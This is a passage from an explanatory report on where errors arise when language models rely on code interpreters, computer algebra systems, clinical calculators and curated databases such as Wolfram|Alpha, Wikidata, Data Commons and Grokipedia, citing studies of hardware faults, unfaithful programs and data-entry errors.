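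Parallel sums vary because rounding makes the order of addition matter. For example, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, but (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. When several processors each add up part of a long list and the program combines their totals as they arrive, the last digits can change from run to run even though every processor works correctly.

### Errors in computer algebra systems

Computer algebra systems can avoid rounding by working with exact integers and formulas, but they are large programs and can contain bugs. In *Misfortunes of a mathematicians' trio using Computer Algebra Systems* (2013), Antonio Durán, Mario Pérez and Juan Varona describe an error in Mathematica. They suspected that certain determinants (single numbers computed from a square table of numbers) could never be negative, and they searched for counterexamples by computer. They used only integers, so rounding could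 not have caused the error.

One of the three mathematicians found apparent counterexamples with Mathematica. Another, who used the rival system Maple, found that they were not counterexamples. Mathematica then produced counterexamples to a related theorem that other mathematicians had proved in 1961, and gave different outputs for the same input. To isolate the fault, the three wrote a short procedure to generate random 14 × 14 matrices with very large entries and asked Mathematica for the same determinant twice. In their printed example, it returned about −3.26 × 10^9768 and then −8.16 × 10^9768. Maple and another system, Sage, agreed on about 1.95 × 10^9762, so both of Mathematica's answers had the wrong sign and were more than a million times too large in magnitude.

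The variation was useful because asking twice was enough to show that something was wrong. If Mathematica had returned the first value both times, only a comparison with another system or a known theorem would have exposed the error. Antonio Durán and two colleagues found the bug in versions 8 to 9.0.1 but not in versions 6 and 7, so years of good results with the older versions were poor evidence about the newer ones. The affected versions are now more than a decade old. No comparable figures exist for how often today's systems go wrong, and the three mathematicians complained that makers of commercial systems do not publish lists of known bugs.

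Two systems can also disagree when neither has a bug. Many functions have several legitimate values, and a system has to choose one. *Big Math and the One-Brain Barrier* (2019) notes that most computer algebra systems differ in their branch cuts, the lines along which a function switches from one choice to another. Even within Python, (-8) ** (1/3) gives a complex number, roughly 1 + 1.73i, while math.cbrt(-8) gives −2. Both are cube roots of −8, and each expression returns the same value every time. The documentation of such systems gives users little help in knowing in advance when an answer is safe. *Mathematical Logic in Computer Science* (2018) describes a case where two systems disagreed and users had to test random inputs to find the faulty one, because they had no formal statement of when either system guaranteed a correct output.

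### Processors that silently miscompute

Every Pentium of the affected design had the same flaw. Large computing companies have since found individual chips that compute incorrectly even though their design is sound. Meta (2025) defines silent data corruption as hardware computing incorrectly without leaving detectable traces, so applications use the wrong results.

Facebook (now Meta) traced one such case to a single core, one of the many processing units on a chip. *Unreliability At Scale* (2021), a commentary by David Rosenthal, quotes the company's account. A program that decompressed files sometimes computed a size of 0 for a file that was not empty and skipped it, so data went missing. The machine's logs contained no errors. The failures looked random until engineers ran the work in a single thread, one step after another. Core 59 then returned 0 every time for the whole-number part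 of 1.1^53, which is 156, but correctly returned 142 for 1.1^52.

Core 59 was therefore deterministic on that calculation, so rerunning it there would have repeated the error, but rerunning it on another core would have exposed the error at once. The fault looked random to people using the whole cluster because the scheduler sent their work to different machines on different days.

Google reported similar faults in *Cores that don't count* (2021), by Peter Hochschild and colleagues, who call the faulty cores mercurial. They withheld exact rates but put the number at "a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines", as *Unreliability At Scale* quotes them. One of these cores made a consistent encryption mistake, so it could correctly decrypt text it had encrypted, but any other core that decrypted the text got gibberish. Checking an answer by working backwards from it exposes the Pentium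 flaw, but fails when the same fault affects both directions.

Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 1,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres cause silent corruption. The figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 hardware platforms, and they regard these as lower bounds because their tests do not catch everything. About 5,000 chips per million have manufacturing defects of any kind that the factory's tests miss, compared with the 100 to 500 or less that the industry expects. Some of these defects cause errors only after months or years of use, so a processor that passed every test when new may fail later.

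Defective chips go wrong fairly often. In tests on known bad processors, Mitra and colleagues found a median of 820,000 incorrect outputs per billion hours, or about one every 51 days of continuous checking. Combined with the rate of 1,000 defective chips per million, this gives a one-second program on a randomly chosen chip about a one in four billion chance of an incorrect output. That figure is rough, because the median doesn't reflect the worst chips and a program that depends on the faulty circuit could fail on every run, as Facebook's did. A post on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, even calls measuring the rate of silent corruption a contradiction in terms. Still, the true figure would have to be millions of times higher to rival the rate of errors that models make when they write the program. Faulty processors therefore matter to a company that runs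 billions of programs a day, but a person with one question can ignore them.

Such companies can repeat part of the work on different hardware. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built Orthrus, a system that rechecks selected operations on other cores and slows the application by 2–6%. When they deliberately introduced errors, it caught 87% of the resulting corruptions with one core set aside for checking and 96% with four.

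### What determinism is good for

Determinism makes a wrong answer much easier to investigate, although it does not make an answer right. Anyone who has the program, its input and a matching environment can rerun it and get the same result. If a model reports a doubling time of 45 years, an auditor can rerun the saved program, get 46.5555, and conclude that the model misreported the result.

Replay is also one of the better ways to find faulty hardware. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective graphics processors from a large cluster that ByteDance uses to train language models. Standard test programs missed more than 60% of defective devices, because many of the faults appeared only with particular data. The team's system reruns the exact training work that preceded a failure, on the same data, and has dealt with 40 incidents of silent corruption at the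 company.

Regression testing, which checks that a change to a program has not broken anything, also depends on determinism. A developer saves the outputs for, say, 500 inputs, makes the change and compares the new outputs with the saved ones. If one output differs and the environment is the same, the change caused it. A developer can't infer this from a language model's sampled output, which can vary between runs even when nothing has changed. A model with a 90% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly will average 450 right answers, but the score will typically vary by six or seven in either direction. A fall from 450 to 440 after an update could easily be due to chance.

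The same stability helps people identify what is at fault. Because the Pentium's errors were repeatable, Tim Coe, an engineer at another company, could work out from the wrong quotients how the chip divided and which table entries were bad. He also predicted much larger errors than the ones Nicely had found. Other engineers then wrote software that avoided the flaw completely by recognising risky divisors and rescaling both numbers before dividing. Customers could test their own machines with a single division, and *Intel's $475 million error* cites a Pentium engineer's view that the outcry was so great because the test was so easy. Once engineers at Facebook could make core 59 fail on demand, they cut the code that reproduced the fault from 430,000 lines to 60.

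When a language model uses an interpreter, the benefits of determinism begin only after the model has written its program. If asked the same question again, the model may write a different program, which the interpreter will run just as consistently. A transcript that keeps only the final answer therefore can't be replayed, even if every tool behind it was deterministic. A developer who wants to trace errors has to save the program, the data it read, the library versions and the result the interpreter returned. With those, a reviewer can confirm what the interpreter did, but not that the program answered the right question.

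## Turning a question into a program or a query

A program or query that a model writes is faithful to the user's question if its correct execution would answer that question. The tool that executes it cannot detect an unfaithful one, because it does not receive the question. Similarly, a proof checker will certify a valid proof of a wrongly stated theorem.

### Three programs that run cleanly

Each line of output below comes from a program that a model might write to find how long the invented country's population takes to double at 1.5% a year:

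```python
import math
print(math.log(2) / math.log(1 + 0.015))   # about 46.6
print(math.log(2) / math.log(1 + 0.15))    # about 5.0
print(1 / 0.015)                           # about 66.7
```

Only the first is faithful to the question. The second uses 0.15 instead of 0.015 for 1.5%, and the third leaves out compounding. All three run without an error message, and each correctly answers some question. A population that grows by 15% a year does double in about 5.0 years. A country of 12 million that adds a fixed 180,000 people a year (1.5% of 12 million) does need 66.7 years to reach 24 million. Finding the mistake therefore requires comparing the code with the question, or its result with an independent estimate of the answer.

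Neither a type check nor a unit check would catch the two wrong programs. A type check tests whether a value is of the right kind, such as a number rather than text. It would stop a program that passed the text "1.5%" to a function that needs a number, but here all three results are ordinary decimals. A unit check tests whether the units fit together. It would reject a program that added people to square kilometres, but all three programs turn a rate per year into a number of years, and 0.015 and 0.15 have the same unit.

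A rough estimate does better, but how much better depends on its precision. Someone who expects "a few decades" will reject 5.0 years but accept 66.7, while the rule of 70 is precise enough to exclude both. Putting the answer back into the problem also works, but only if the numbers used in the check come from the original question. A check that reuses the mistaken 0.15 will pass the wrong answer, because 1.15 to the power 4.96 is 2.

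A question with more than one reasonable meaning can have more than one faithful program. If 1.5% is a continuous growth rate, the doubling time is ln 2 / 0.015, or 46.2 years. At this rate, the difference from annual compounding would rarely matter. At 50% a year, annual compounding gives 1.7 years and continuous growth gives 1.4, so a careful answer would include which reading was used.

### The main kinds of formulation error

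Unit errors often come from a tool's conventions. Python's sine function takes angles in radians, so math.sin(30) returns −0.988, although the sine of 30 degrees is 0.5. Models can also convert numbers that need no conversion. In *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), models wrote Python for the formulas that doctors use to estimate such things as kidney function and disease risk. Some of the programs applied unrequested unit conversions even when the models had the right formula and inputs.

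A wrong formula may differ from the right one in a single input. The Cockcroft-Gault equation, which estimates how fast the kidneys clear a waste product from the blood, uses body weight, but conventions differ on whether that should be the patient's actual weight or an ideal weight for their height. In one of the team's cases, a program written with the formula provided used an ideal weight of 52.8 kg and returned the correct 40.96, while a program written without it used the actual weight of 61.0 kg and returned 46.81, about 14% too high.

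Boundary conditions determine which values a rule includes and where a count starts and stops. If a risk score gives a point to patients aged 65 or over, a program that tests for "age > 65" is wrong only for patients who are 65, and a few test cases may well miss the error. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues also found errors of this kind, in which programs used the band next to the correct one in a scoring table.

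The choice between whole numbers and decimals can matter as much as the formula. Suppose the question about the invented country asks for the first annual count in which the population has at least doubled. The formula gives 46.56 years, which Python's int function cuts to 46. But after 46 years the population is only 23.8 million, just short of double, so the program should round up to 47.

Notation is ambiguous when a user and a tool interpret the same symbols differently. In Python, math.log(1000) is the natural logarithm, about 6.9, while an engineer who writes "log 1000" may well mean the base-10 logarithm, which is 3. A code interpreter follows fixed rules that a model can learn, but a knowledge engine that accepts plain English has to guess what the input means. Wolfram|Alpha's developer guide, *Full Results API*, lists the guesses its engine makes. The letter "m" may stand for metres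 or minutes, "3 1/2" may be three and a half or three times a half, and "12/11/1996" may fall in November or December. "Doppler shift" may call for the classical formula or the relativistic one.

A short clarification in the prompt can help a lot with date questions. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues added two lines to their prompt. One covered legal variable names, and the other explained that the notes put the month before the day and how to build dates from the numbers. Accuracy on the 60 date questions rose from 33% to 59% for their smaller model and from 93% to 100% for the larger. They chose these lines after seeing results on the same test, so the figures may somewhat overstate the gain.

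A knowledge engine also has to match each name to an entity, meaning the particular person, place or thing in its store. In an example from Wolfram, the query "properties of diamond" returns nine other readings, including a surname, a glacier and a consumer brand, followed by data on the mineral. This is an advantage over an interpreter, because the output shows which question the engine answered. The user may not benefit, though. The sample instructions for models in Wolfram|Alpha's *LLM API* recommend choosing a more relevant reading when the result doesn't fit, "without explaining the initial result", and asking the user only when unsure.

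Wikidata queries leave more to the model, which has to find the identifier of each entity and property, such as "date of birth". *SAGA* (2026) sorts 111 wrong answers from SPINACH, an agent that writes such queries. In 33.3% of them, the agent had the wrong entity, and in 29.7%, the entity and properties were right but the query was badly built. In the largest group, 36.9%, the agent used a property that doesn't apply to that type of entity, such as one meant for biological species in a query about a person. A type check would catch this mistake, unlike the one in the doubling problem. *GRASP* (2025) describes a model that made up properties instead of searching for them, even after its queries had failed. When Wikidata could store the same information in several ways, the model also sometimes chose the wrong one.

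### The 2023 test of GPT-4 with two plug-ins

*Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (Davis and Aaronson, 2023) is the best-known early study of this step. Between June and August 2023, Davis and Aaronson gave GPT-4 a set of 105 original science and mathematics problems at school and college level, once with each plug-in. They prepared the answers in advance, started a new chat for almost every problem, and read all the output themselves. Davis (2024) later gave the same problems, without either plug-in, to OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

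| Problem set | GPT-4 with Wolfram plug-in | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | o1-preview, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 numerical problems with arbitrary details | 8.25 | 10 | 24 |
| 53 problems that need no calculation | 30.7 | 34.2 | 48 |
| 20 numerical problems of more natural interest | 14.3 | 13.8 | 18 |

(Random guessing would score 22.6 on the set of 53.)

Davis and Aaronson attributed many of GPT-4's failures to the "interface", meaning its trouble posing problems to a plug-in in a way that produced a useful answer. It called Wolfram|Alpha 40 times for the date of the Hundred Years' War without success, although it could give the date without a tool. On a question about twin stars, Wolfram|Alpha returned the correct distance in metres, but GPT-4 made eight calls without getting it converted into astronomical units. In another case, GPT-4 got back an exact fraction with more than 1,500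 digits in the numerator and denominator but didn't ask for a decimal. Some calls accomplished nothing, such as one that sent Wolfram|Alpha the equation F = ma and got "a m" back.

Those failures were mostly easy to see. The larger problem was faulty analysis that produced a definite but wrong answer. With Code Interpreter, GPT-4 failed 22 of the 32 arbitrary problems, and Davis and Aaronson's notes attribute only one of these failures to a possible miscalculation. In most of the others, GPT-4 used a wrong formula, analysed the problem incorrectly or misunderstood it.

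One of the problems is to find when one bank account overtakes another. Joe starts with $1,000, earns 5% every 31 December and adds $500 every 1 January. Jim starts with $900, earns 10% and adds nothing. A short loop finds when Jim has more, and GPT-4 wrote one when it had the Wolfram plug-in. When it had Code Interpreter instead, it never ran any code, worked through the years in prose and got the answer wrong. Even with a correct loop, it is easy to get the date wrong. The loop stops after 53 rounds, which suggests 2053, but Jim's account overtakes Joe's on the last day of 2052.

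People make these mistakes too. In September 2024 Davis and Aaronson noticed that their code for one problem omitted a division by 2, and that the question didn't give a unit of length. The code had run without an error, and for about a year their published answer had been too small by a factor of four.

They warn that the test was too small and haphazard for statistical conclusions, and they ran few problems on GPT-4 alone, so the scores don't show how much the plug-ins helped. The comparison with o1-preview is more informative. *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (Davis, 2024) counts 90 of the 105 answers as right. o1-preview ran without the plug-ins, so the executor can't explain the improvement. The answers had been online for a year, although Davis doubts that this mattered much. o1-preview also repeated some old errors. It treated two positively charged nuclei as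 attracting each other, and its answer about the bank accounts was off by one.

### Formulation errors in newer models

Studies from 2026 still find that programs fail more often by answering the wrong question than by crashing. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2026) classifies the failures of four models that wrote programs for an interpreter to run. Wrong answers made up between 56% and 82% of each model's failures, and the rest were syntax errors, crashes and programs that ran out of time. On smaller selections of problems, GPT-5.4 got 54.0% right with the same method and Claude Opus 4.6 got 77.5%. The two models were tested on different selections, so these figures can't be used to rank them, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

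Unfaithful programs are also harder to repair, because they produce no error message to show the model where to look. *SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied optimisation problems from industry, in which a model has to translate a description into an objective and a set of constraints for a solver. It separated programs that fail to run, or that the solver finds impossible to satisfy, from programs that return a value but misrepresent the problem. The second group was larger. After three rounds of reviewing its own work, the model had corrected 66.7% of the errors in the first group and only 21.4% of those in the second.

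Ocampo Osorio and colleagues saw the same thing in medicine. When a program returned no value, they showed the model the error message and let it try once more. On 440 cases, the retry raised the smaller model's accuracy from 39.7% to 39.8% and left the larger model's at about 57.5%. Nearly all the programs already ran, so there were few failures to fix.

Zhou and colleagues had more success by training a second model to score how well a program matches the problem description. They trained it on pairs of programs, one correct and one incorrect, that both ran. When the score was low, the system went back to choosing an approach before rewriting any equations. Accuracy on the industrial problems reached 64.3%, compared with 47.6% for a single attempt by the same small model, but more than a third of the answers were still wrong.

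### Whether narrower tools leave less room for error

A purpose-built calculator fixes the formula, the units and the boundaries in advance, so the model only has to choose the calculator and supply the inputs. Medicine is a good place to test whether this helps, because doctors already use hundreds of standard formulas and scores.

Alex Goodell and colleagues made the comparison in 2025 on 48 clinical calculation tasks. They first found that ChatGPT without tools was wrong in about a third of trials. They then gave models one of three aids: retrieved documents, a code interpreter, or calculators written for the tasks, which they released as OpenMedCalc. According to the review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, the calculators cut wrong answers from 88% to 16% for agents based on Meta's LLaMA and from 64% to 4.8% for those based on GPT.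 The calculators also did better than the other two aids.

Ocampo Osorio and colleagues measured the gap between calculators and free-form code more closely. They tested two open Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, on 1,100 patient notes covering 55 calculations. Hand-written calculators were available for 22 of the calculations, or 440 of the notes.

| What the model had to do on the 440 notes | Smaller model | Larger model |
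|---|---|---|
| Find the inputs and pass them to a hand-written calculator | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Find the inputs, recall the formula and write the program | 39.6% | 57.6% |
| Write the program, given the formula and the correct inputs | 84.2% | 98.6% |

Narrow tools did much better in the first two rows, and the third row suggests why. Once the larger model had the formula and the inputs, its own programs were almost as accurate as the calculators, which get all of these cases right when their inputs are correct. Much of a calculator's value therefore seems to come from its verified formula and list of inputs, and a developer can give both to a model that writes code. The smaller model still made many mistakes when it had them. Both models are also weak by current standards. Claude Sonnet 4.6, writing and running its own Python, averaged 86.2% on a version of the full test.

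Somebody has to write each calculator by hand, and the 22 in this study left 60% of the notes without an answer. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, had GPT-5.5 write all 55 calculators once, for reuse on every later patient, while a smaller model extracted the inputs from each note. When GPT-5.5 wrote the calculators from memory, they were right on 74.5% of cases with correct inputs. They never crashed, so all their errors were silent. Looking up the rules on the web and testing each calculator on eight examples raised accuracy to 94.9%.

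The complete system answered 86.7% of the notes correctly. Of its 146 wrong answers, 80 came from the inputs and 66 from the calculators or the form of their output. In one input error, the extracting model did not infer high cholesterol from a prescription for atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. As a result, a score for patients with chest pain came out as 4 instead of 5, an error of a kind that a narrow tool cannot detect or correct.

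An error of the second kind came from a calculator that converts doses between steroids. It searched the drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Because the longer word contains the shorter one, it treated hydrocortisone as cortisone and returned 4.89 mg where the reference answer was 6.03 mg. Eight random test cases had not exposed the error. A program written afresh for each patient might make this mistake only occasionally. A shared calculator will repeat it for everyone who takes hydrocortisone by mouth, but one correction fixes it for all of them.

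Even experts find it hard to write the rules down correctly. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues audited the 55 formula descriptions they had prepared for their models and found that 28 were wrong or incomplete. They corrected these before the final runs. They also raised concerns about the coefficients, use or version of 16 of the 55 formulas. Current medical guidelines have replaced four of them, so doctors should no longer use their results, even when a calculator computes them correctly.

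A model with several narrow tools can also pick the wrong one. In *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support*, Wan, Jin and colleagues (2025) asked models which of several medical calculators suited a case. The best model, OpenAI's o1, answered 66.0% of 100 questions correctly, compared with an average of 79.5% for two people.

Ocampo Osorio and colleagues recommend using a verified calculator where one exists, writing a program where none does, and giving no answer where neither can be trusted. The calculators helped the smaller model more. With the formula and correct inputs supplied, using the hand-written calculators first and programs for the rest raised accuracy on all 1,100 notes from 75.3% to 81.6% for the smaller model and from 90.5% to 91.1% for the larger one.

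## Curated knowledge and its errors

A curated knowledge engine can return a correct figure for a slightly different question from the one the user asked. Suppose a country has 12 million people and covers 48,000 square kilometres, of which 8,000 are lakes. Its population density is 250 per square kilometre of total area, or 300 per square kilometre of land, and a careful curator could store either figure. A neighbouring country with no lakes and 275 people per square kilometre is more crowded by total area but less crowded by land area, so a model needs to check which area the stored figure uses before comparing the two.

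### What curation adds

A curated engine answers a question with a value that someone chose to store and gave a defined meaning. Document retrieval returns a passage written for some other purpose, and the model has to find the value and work out what it refers to. Some engines also compute new values from stored ones. If an engine divides a stored population by a stored area, an error in either carries over into the density.

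Wolfram describes its data as human-curated, high-quality and continuously updated, with "unambiguous semantics". It argues that because the data is structured, its software can compute with it exactly and check that units are consistent. On its Foundation Tool page, Wolfram adds that it does not scrape the data from websites, that it reviews the data internally, and that each answer includes the code that produced it.

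These claims come from the vendor, which gives no error rate, and there seems to be no independent audit of the data. In 2023, Davis and Aaronson tested how GPT-4 put problems to Wolfram|Alpha, not whether the stored facts were right. Even if the vendor's claims are accurate, they cover less than they seem to. Unambiguous semantics means that each stored quantity has one definition, but the user may have had another in mind. The code lets a user confirm that the tool divided a population by an area, but not that the population figure is right.

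### Where errors enter

A population density starts with a census and a land survey, and goes through several more stages before a model reads it. Each row of this table shows how a single error would affect the invented country's density, which should be 250 when calculated using total area.

| Stage | Example of an error | Density returned |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The survey office puts the area at 50,000 km² | 240 |
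| Extraction | A script reads "48.000", with a point marking the thousands, as 48 | 250,000 |
| Unit conversion | The source gives 18,533 square miles, and a script multiplies by 1.609 (the factor for miles) instead of 2.59 | 402 |
| Matching to an entity | A script uses the area of a province with the same name, 6,000 km² | 2,000 |
| Definition | The curator uses land area and doesn't label it | 300 |
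| Update | The population figure is ten years old, and the country grows by 1.5% a year | 215 |
| Delivery | The service rounds the population to 10 million before dividing | 208 |

A model could reject 250,000 as absurd and might be suspicious of 2,000. The other five values are ordinary densities for a country, so they would pass a plausibility check.

### Gene names that became dates

Researchers have measured one extraction error unusually well. Geneticists often keep lists of genes in spreadsheets, and one human gene used to have the symbol SEPT9. Microsoft Excel converts this symbol to the date 9 September without warning. A spreadsheet stores a date as the number of days since the start of 1900, so a later change of format can turn the symbol into a five-digit number.

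Ziemann and colleagues (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, screened 35,175 Excel files from 18 journals. Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704, or 19.6%, had errors of this kind. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, found errors in 3,436 of 11,117 papers from 2014 to 2020, or 30.9%, and the yearly rate stayed between 28% and 33%. They had expected a decline because the 2016 result attracted a lot of attention. The second study covered far more journals and also looked for the five-digit numbers, so the rise from 19.6% doesn't mean that geneticists had become more careless. Both figures count any paper with at least one error, even one among thousands of entries, so the share of individual gene names that are wrong is probably much lower.

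The committee that names human genes eventually renamed the ones Excel turns into dates, so SEPT1 became SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 became MARCHF1. But people still use old files and names, and the errors persist. *Gene Updater*, which describes a tool for repairing them, reports date errors in 28 of 81 files with gene symbols from June 2022. Some can't be repaired unless another column identifies the gene, because MARC1 and MARCH1 are different genes and both become Mar-01. A model that analyses such a file in Python won't convert more names to dates, but its program will still read the existing dates in place of gene names.

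A British database of Covid patients had a similar problem with real dates. *A pipeline to further enhance quality, integrity and reusability* reports that three hospitals systematically mixed up the British order of day and month with the American one. A program that reads the month first gives an error for 13/04/2020, because there is no thirteenth month, but it reads 05/04/2020, which is 5 April in Britain, as 4 May without warning. An earlier clean-up had corrected only the impossible dates.

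The silent errors showed up only when dates were compared. Some patients appeared to have died before reaching hospital, and far too many events fell on the 1st and 4th of the month. Most of the records came from the pandemic waves of April 2020 and January 2021, and swapping the day and the month turns April into the 4th and January into the 1st.

### How often Wikidata is wrong

Wikidata is easier to audit than a commercial database because anyone can download its contents and history. In October 2025 it held about 119 million entries, and around 24,000 volunteers were adding to it each month, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025).

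The broadest study, *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021), compared 311 weekly copies of the database, which held 1.15 billion statements by the end of 2020. Editors had permanently removed 76.5 million statements and marked another 10 million as deprecated, a label that keeps a superseded or discredited statement on record, such as the claim that Pluto is a planet. These numbers are not error counts, because about a quarter of the removals came from merging more than two million duplicate entries, and for 61.5% of the removed dates editors had only changed the format.

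Shenoy and colleagues also tested statements against rules that Wikidata's editors write for its properties. One rule requires anything with an occupation to be a person, an animal, a robot or one of a few other types. Statements broke mandatory rules 0.08% of the time, ordinary rules 0.76% and suggested rules 20.3%. The first two rates are low, but the rules test only whether statements fit together, and a wrong birth year breaks none of them. Sometimes the rule is wrong. All 64 statements that used the property "towards" broke a rule reserving it for transport stops, but 28 of them correctly gave the direction of blood flow in veins.

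To measure factual errors, someone has to compare statements with outside evidence. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a study of how many facts language models remember, includes an audit of 557 questions whose answers came from Wikidata, mostly about obscure subjects. It compares about 120 facts with other information on the web, with these results among others:

| Type of fact | Share that passed | Typical error |
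|---|---|---|
| Where a river ends | 100% | none |
| Founding year | about 95% | wrong year |
| Founder | 75% | an organisation instead of a person |
| Creator of a sculpture | about 70% | the foundry that cast the bronze |
| Screenwriter | 50% | the author of the story |
| Headquarters | 25% | a former address |

The percentages are rough, because the 120 checks cover ten types of fact, about a dozen each, and a coding agent ran the study's experiments under its author's direction. The web pages may also have copied errors from Wikidata, which the checks would then miss. But the pattern makes sense, because companies move and rivers rarely change where they end. Wikidata still placed the video-streaming company Roku in Los Gatos, although Roku had moved to San Jose in 2019. The errors about sculptures come from a loose definition of "creator". For example, Wikidata credited Giacometti's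 *L'Homme qui marche I* to the bronze foundry Susse Frères.

A single reliability figure for Wikidata would therefore be of little use to a model. For founding years, the database is a far better source than a model's memory. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reports that, on average, only 26% of a large collection of models, many of them small, could give the founding year of the most obscure entities. For headquarters, a recent model that has read about the move could well be right when the database is wrong. When the audit corrected wrong answers taken from Wikidata, the questions turned out to be much easier, because models marked wrong had been right.

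Matching errors affect other databases too. The same study took citation counts from OpenAlex, a database of research papers, and found that models failed to recognise some computer scientists who seemed to be among the most cited in their fields. OpenAlex had credited them with citations that belonged to people with the same names in chemistry, atmospheric science or medicine.

### What a reference proves

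Every Wikidata statement is supposed to have at least one reference, and editors can also record details such as the date and the method of measurement. *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (2026) gives the example of a place called Albany, whose per capita income is listed as 31,800 New Zealand dollars, dated 2018 and sourced to the New Zealand census. With these details, a model can tell that the figure is several years old and doesn't describe Albany, New York, which it couldn't tell from the number alone.

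Many statements lack such details. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024) counts 53 statements about Václav Havel, the Czech president, that had no reference although Wikidata's rules required one. Other statements cite only the Wikimedia project they came from. *SQuIREL* (2026), which proposes a way of scoring Wikidata entries, excludes these references because they violate Wikidata's policy.

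If the project is Wikipedia, the reader then has to check Wikipedia's sources. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) did this for articles about notable people and found that about 27% of the claims annotated in the main text had no support in the publicly accessible sources that the articles cited. Many of these claims may still be true, but at that rate a citation is weaker evidence than it appears to be.

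### Data Commons and other direct connections

Google's Data Commons combines public statistics from the United Nations, census bureaus, health agencies and similar bodies. In *Knowing When to Ask* (September 2024), Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues trained versions of Google's Gemma models, called DataGemma, to consult it. In one method, the model wrote a question in plain English next to its own figure. Software turned the question into a database query and displayed the result beside the model's figure.

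| Result on 101 test queries | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Figures compared | 366 | 114 |
| Data Commons right | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Model right | 4.9% | 16.7% |
| Both right | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Both wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |

These results let us calculate how much a disagreement should count without assuming that the errors are independent. For the smaller model, only Data Commons was right in 55.5% of cases (57.7 minus 2.2) and only the model was right in 2.7%, so the odds favoured the database by about 20 to 1, compared with 7 to 1 for the larger model. Both models should have deferred to the database, but they would still have given a wrong figure about 40% of the time.

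Radhakrishnan and colleagues trace most of these errors to the interface, which often returned a related statistic when it lacked the right one. This accounted for 26.5% of the smaller model's figures and 21.1% of the larger's. In about 7% of cases for each, the model had asked an unsuitable question. They don't blame the official statistics themselves.

In the second method, Gemini 1.5 Pro received whole tables from Data Commons before it wrote its answer. About 99% of the figures it cited matched the tables, whereas only 39% of the 28 figures it gave without them were accurate. Its conclusions were less reliable, with 72% to 76% of them sound. In one case, it treated a median age of 35 as evidence of a large population of young professionals and families. Only 24 to 29 of the 101 answers used any statistics from the database. People connected with the project wrote the queries and did most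 of the judging, and all of these models are now obsolete.

Connecting a model to these databases has since become much easier. In September 2025, Google released a Model Context Protocol server for Data Commons to help reduce models' false statements (Shah, 2025, *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*). *Access public data insights faster* (Moscoe, 2026) announced a free version hosted by Google. Neither announcement includes figures on how often the answers are right, so the 2024 experiments remain the more informative evidence about Data Commons, although today's models probably write better queries.

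In October 2025, Wikimedia Deutschland launched a search service that represents Wikidata's statements as vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. A model can describe what it wants in ordinary words instead of guessing an identifier, which should help with the wrong entities that *SAGA* found in a third of SPINACH's failures. But similarity search returns the nearest entries even if none of them fits, so it could repeat the most common error of the Data Commons interface. Wikimedia Deutschland advertises the data as verified and always up to date, but the 2026 audit suggests that this is untrue for at least company headquarters.

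### When an error returns as its own confirmation

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk launched on 27 October 2025, resembles a curated source, but the language model Grok writes and edits its articles. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared 883,858 of its first articles with Wikipedia's. (Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise but did this study independently.) Of these Grokipedia articles, 56% carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. Some articles without the notice were copies too, including one on an Indian power station that repeated Wikipedia's ungrammatical "Commissioned on 1996".

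Copying matters because agreement between sources is normally good evidence. Suppose two sources each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time. If they are independent and agree, the odds that they are right are 19 × 19, or 361 to 1. If one copied the other, the second source adds no evidence and the odds remain 19 to 1. If there is an even chance that it copied, the odds are only about 35 to 1. Grokipedia's citations do little to reveal copying from Wikipedia, because only 445 of them, about one in 100,000, led to Wikipedia or its sister sites.

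An error can also come back to the model that made it. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 citations to publicly shared conversations with Grok. For example, Grokipedia's article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt cited one for a claim about the aftermath of a food scandal. The user had begun that conversation by asking Grok to dig up dirt on him, and Grok's reply ended with a warning that some of it was speculative. The article omitted that warning. If a chatbot now looks Verhofstadt up and cites Grokipedia, the claim appears to come from an encyclopedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis call this "LLM auto-citogenesis".

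Chatbots cite Grokipedia. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* describes Guardian tests in which the model used it for claims about Iran and a British historian. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* quotes a report in The Verge that Google's AI products and others had begun citing it too, though Grokipedia remained a minor source. The marketing company Ahrefs later counted 356,200 AI citations of Grokipedia and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, about 70 times as many, according to Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026). Grokipedia's direct effect is therefore still small, but citation counts miss any copies of its text on other sites.

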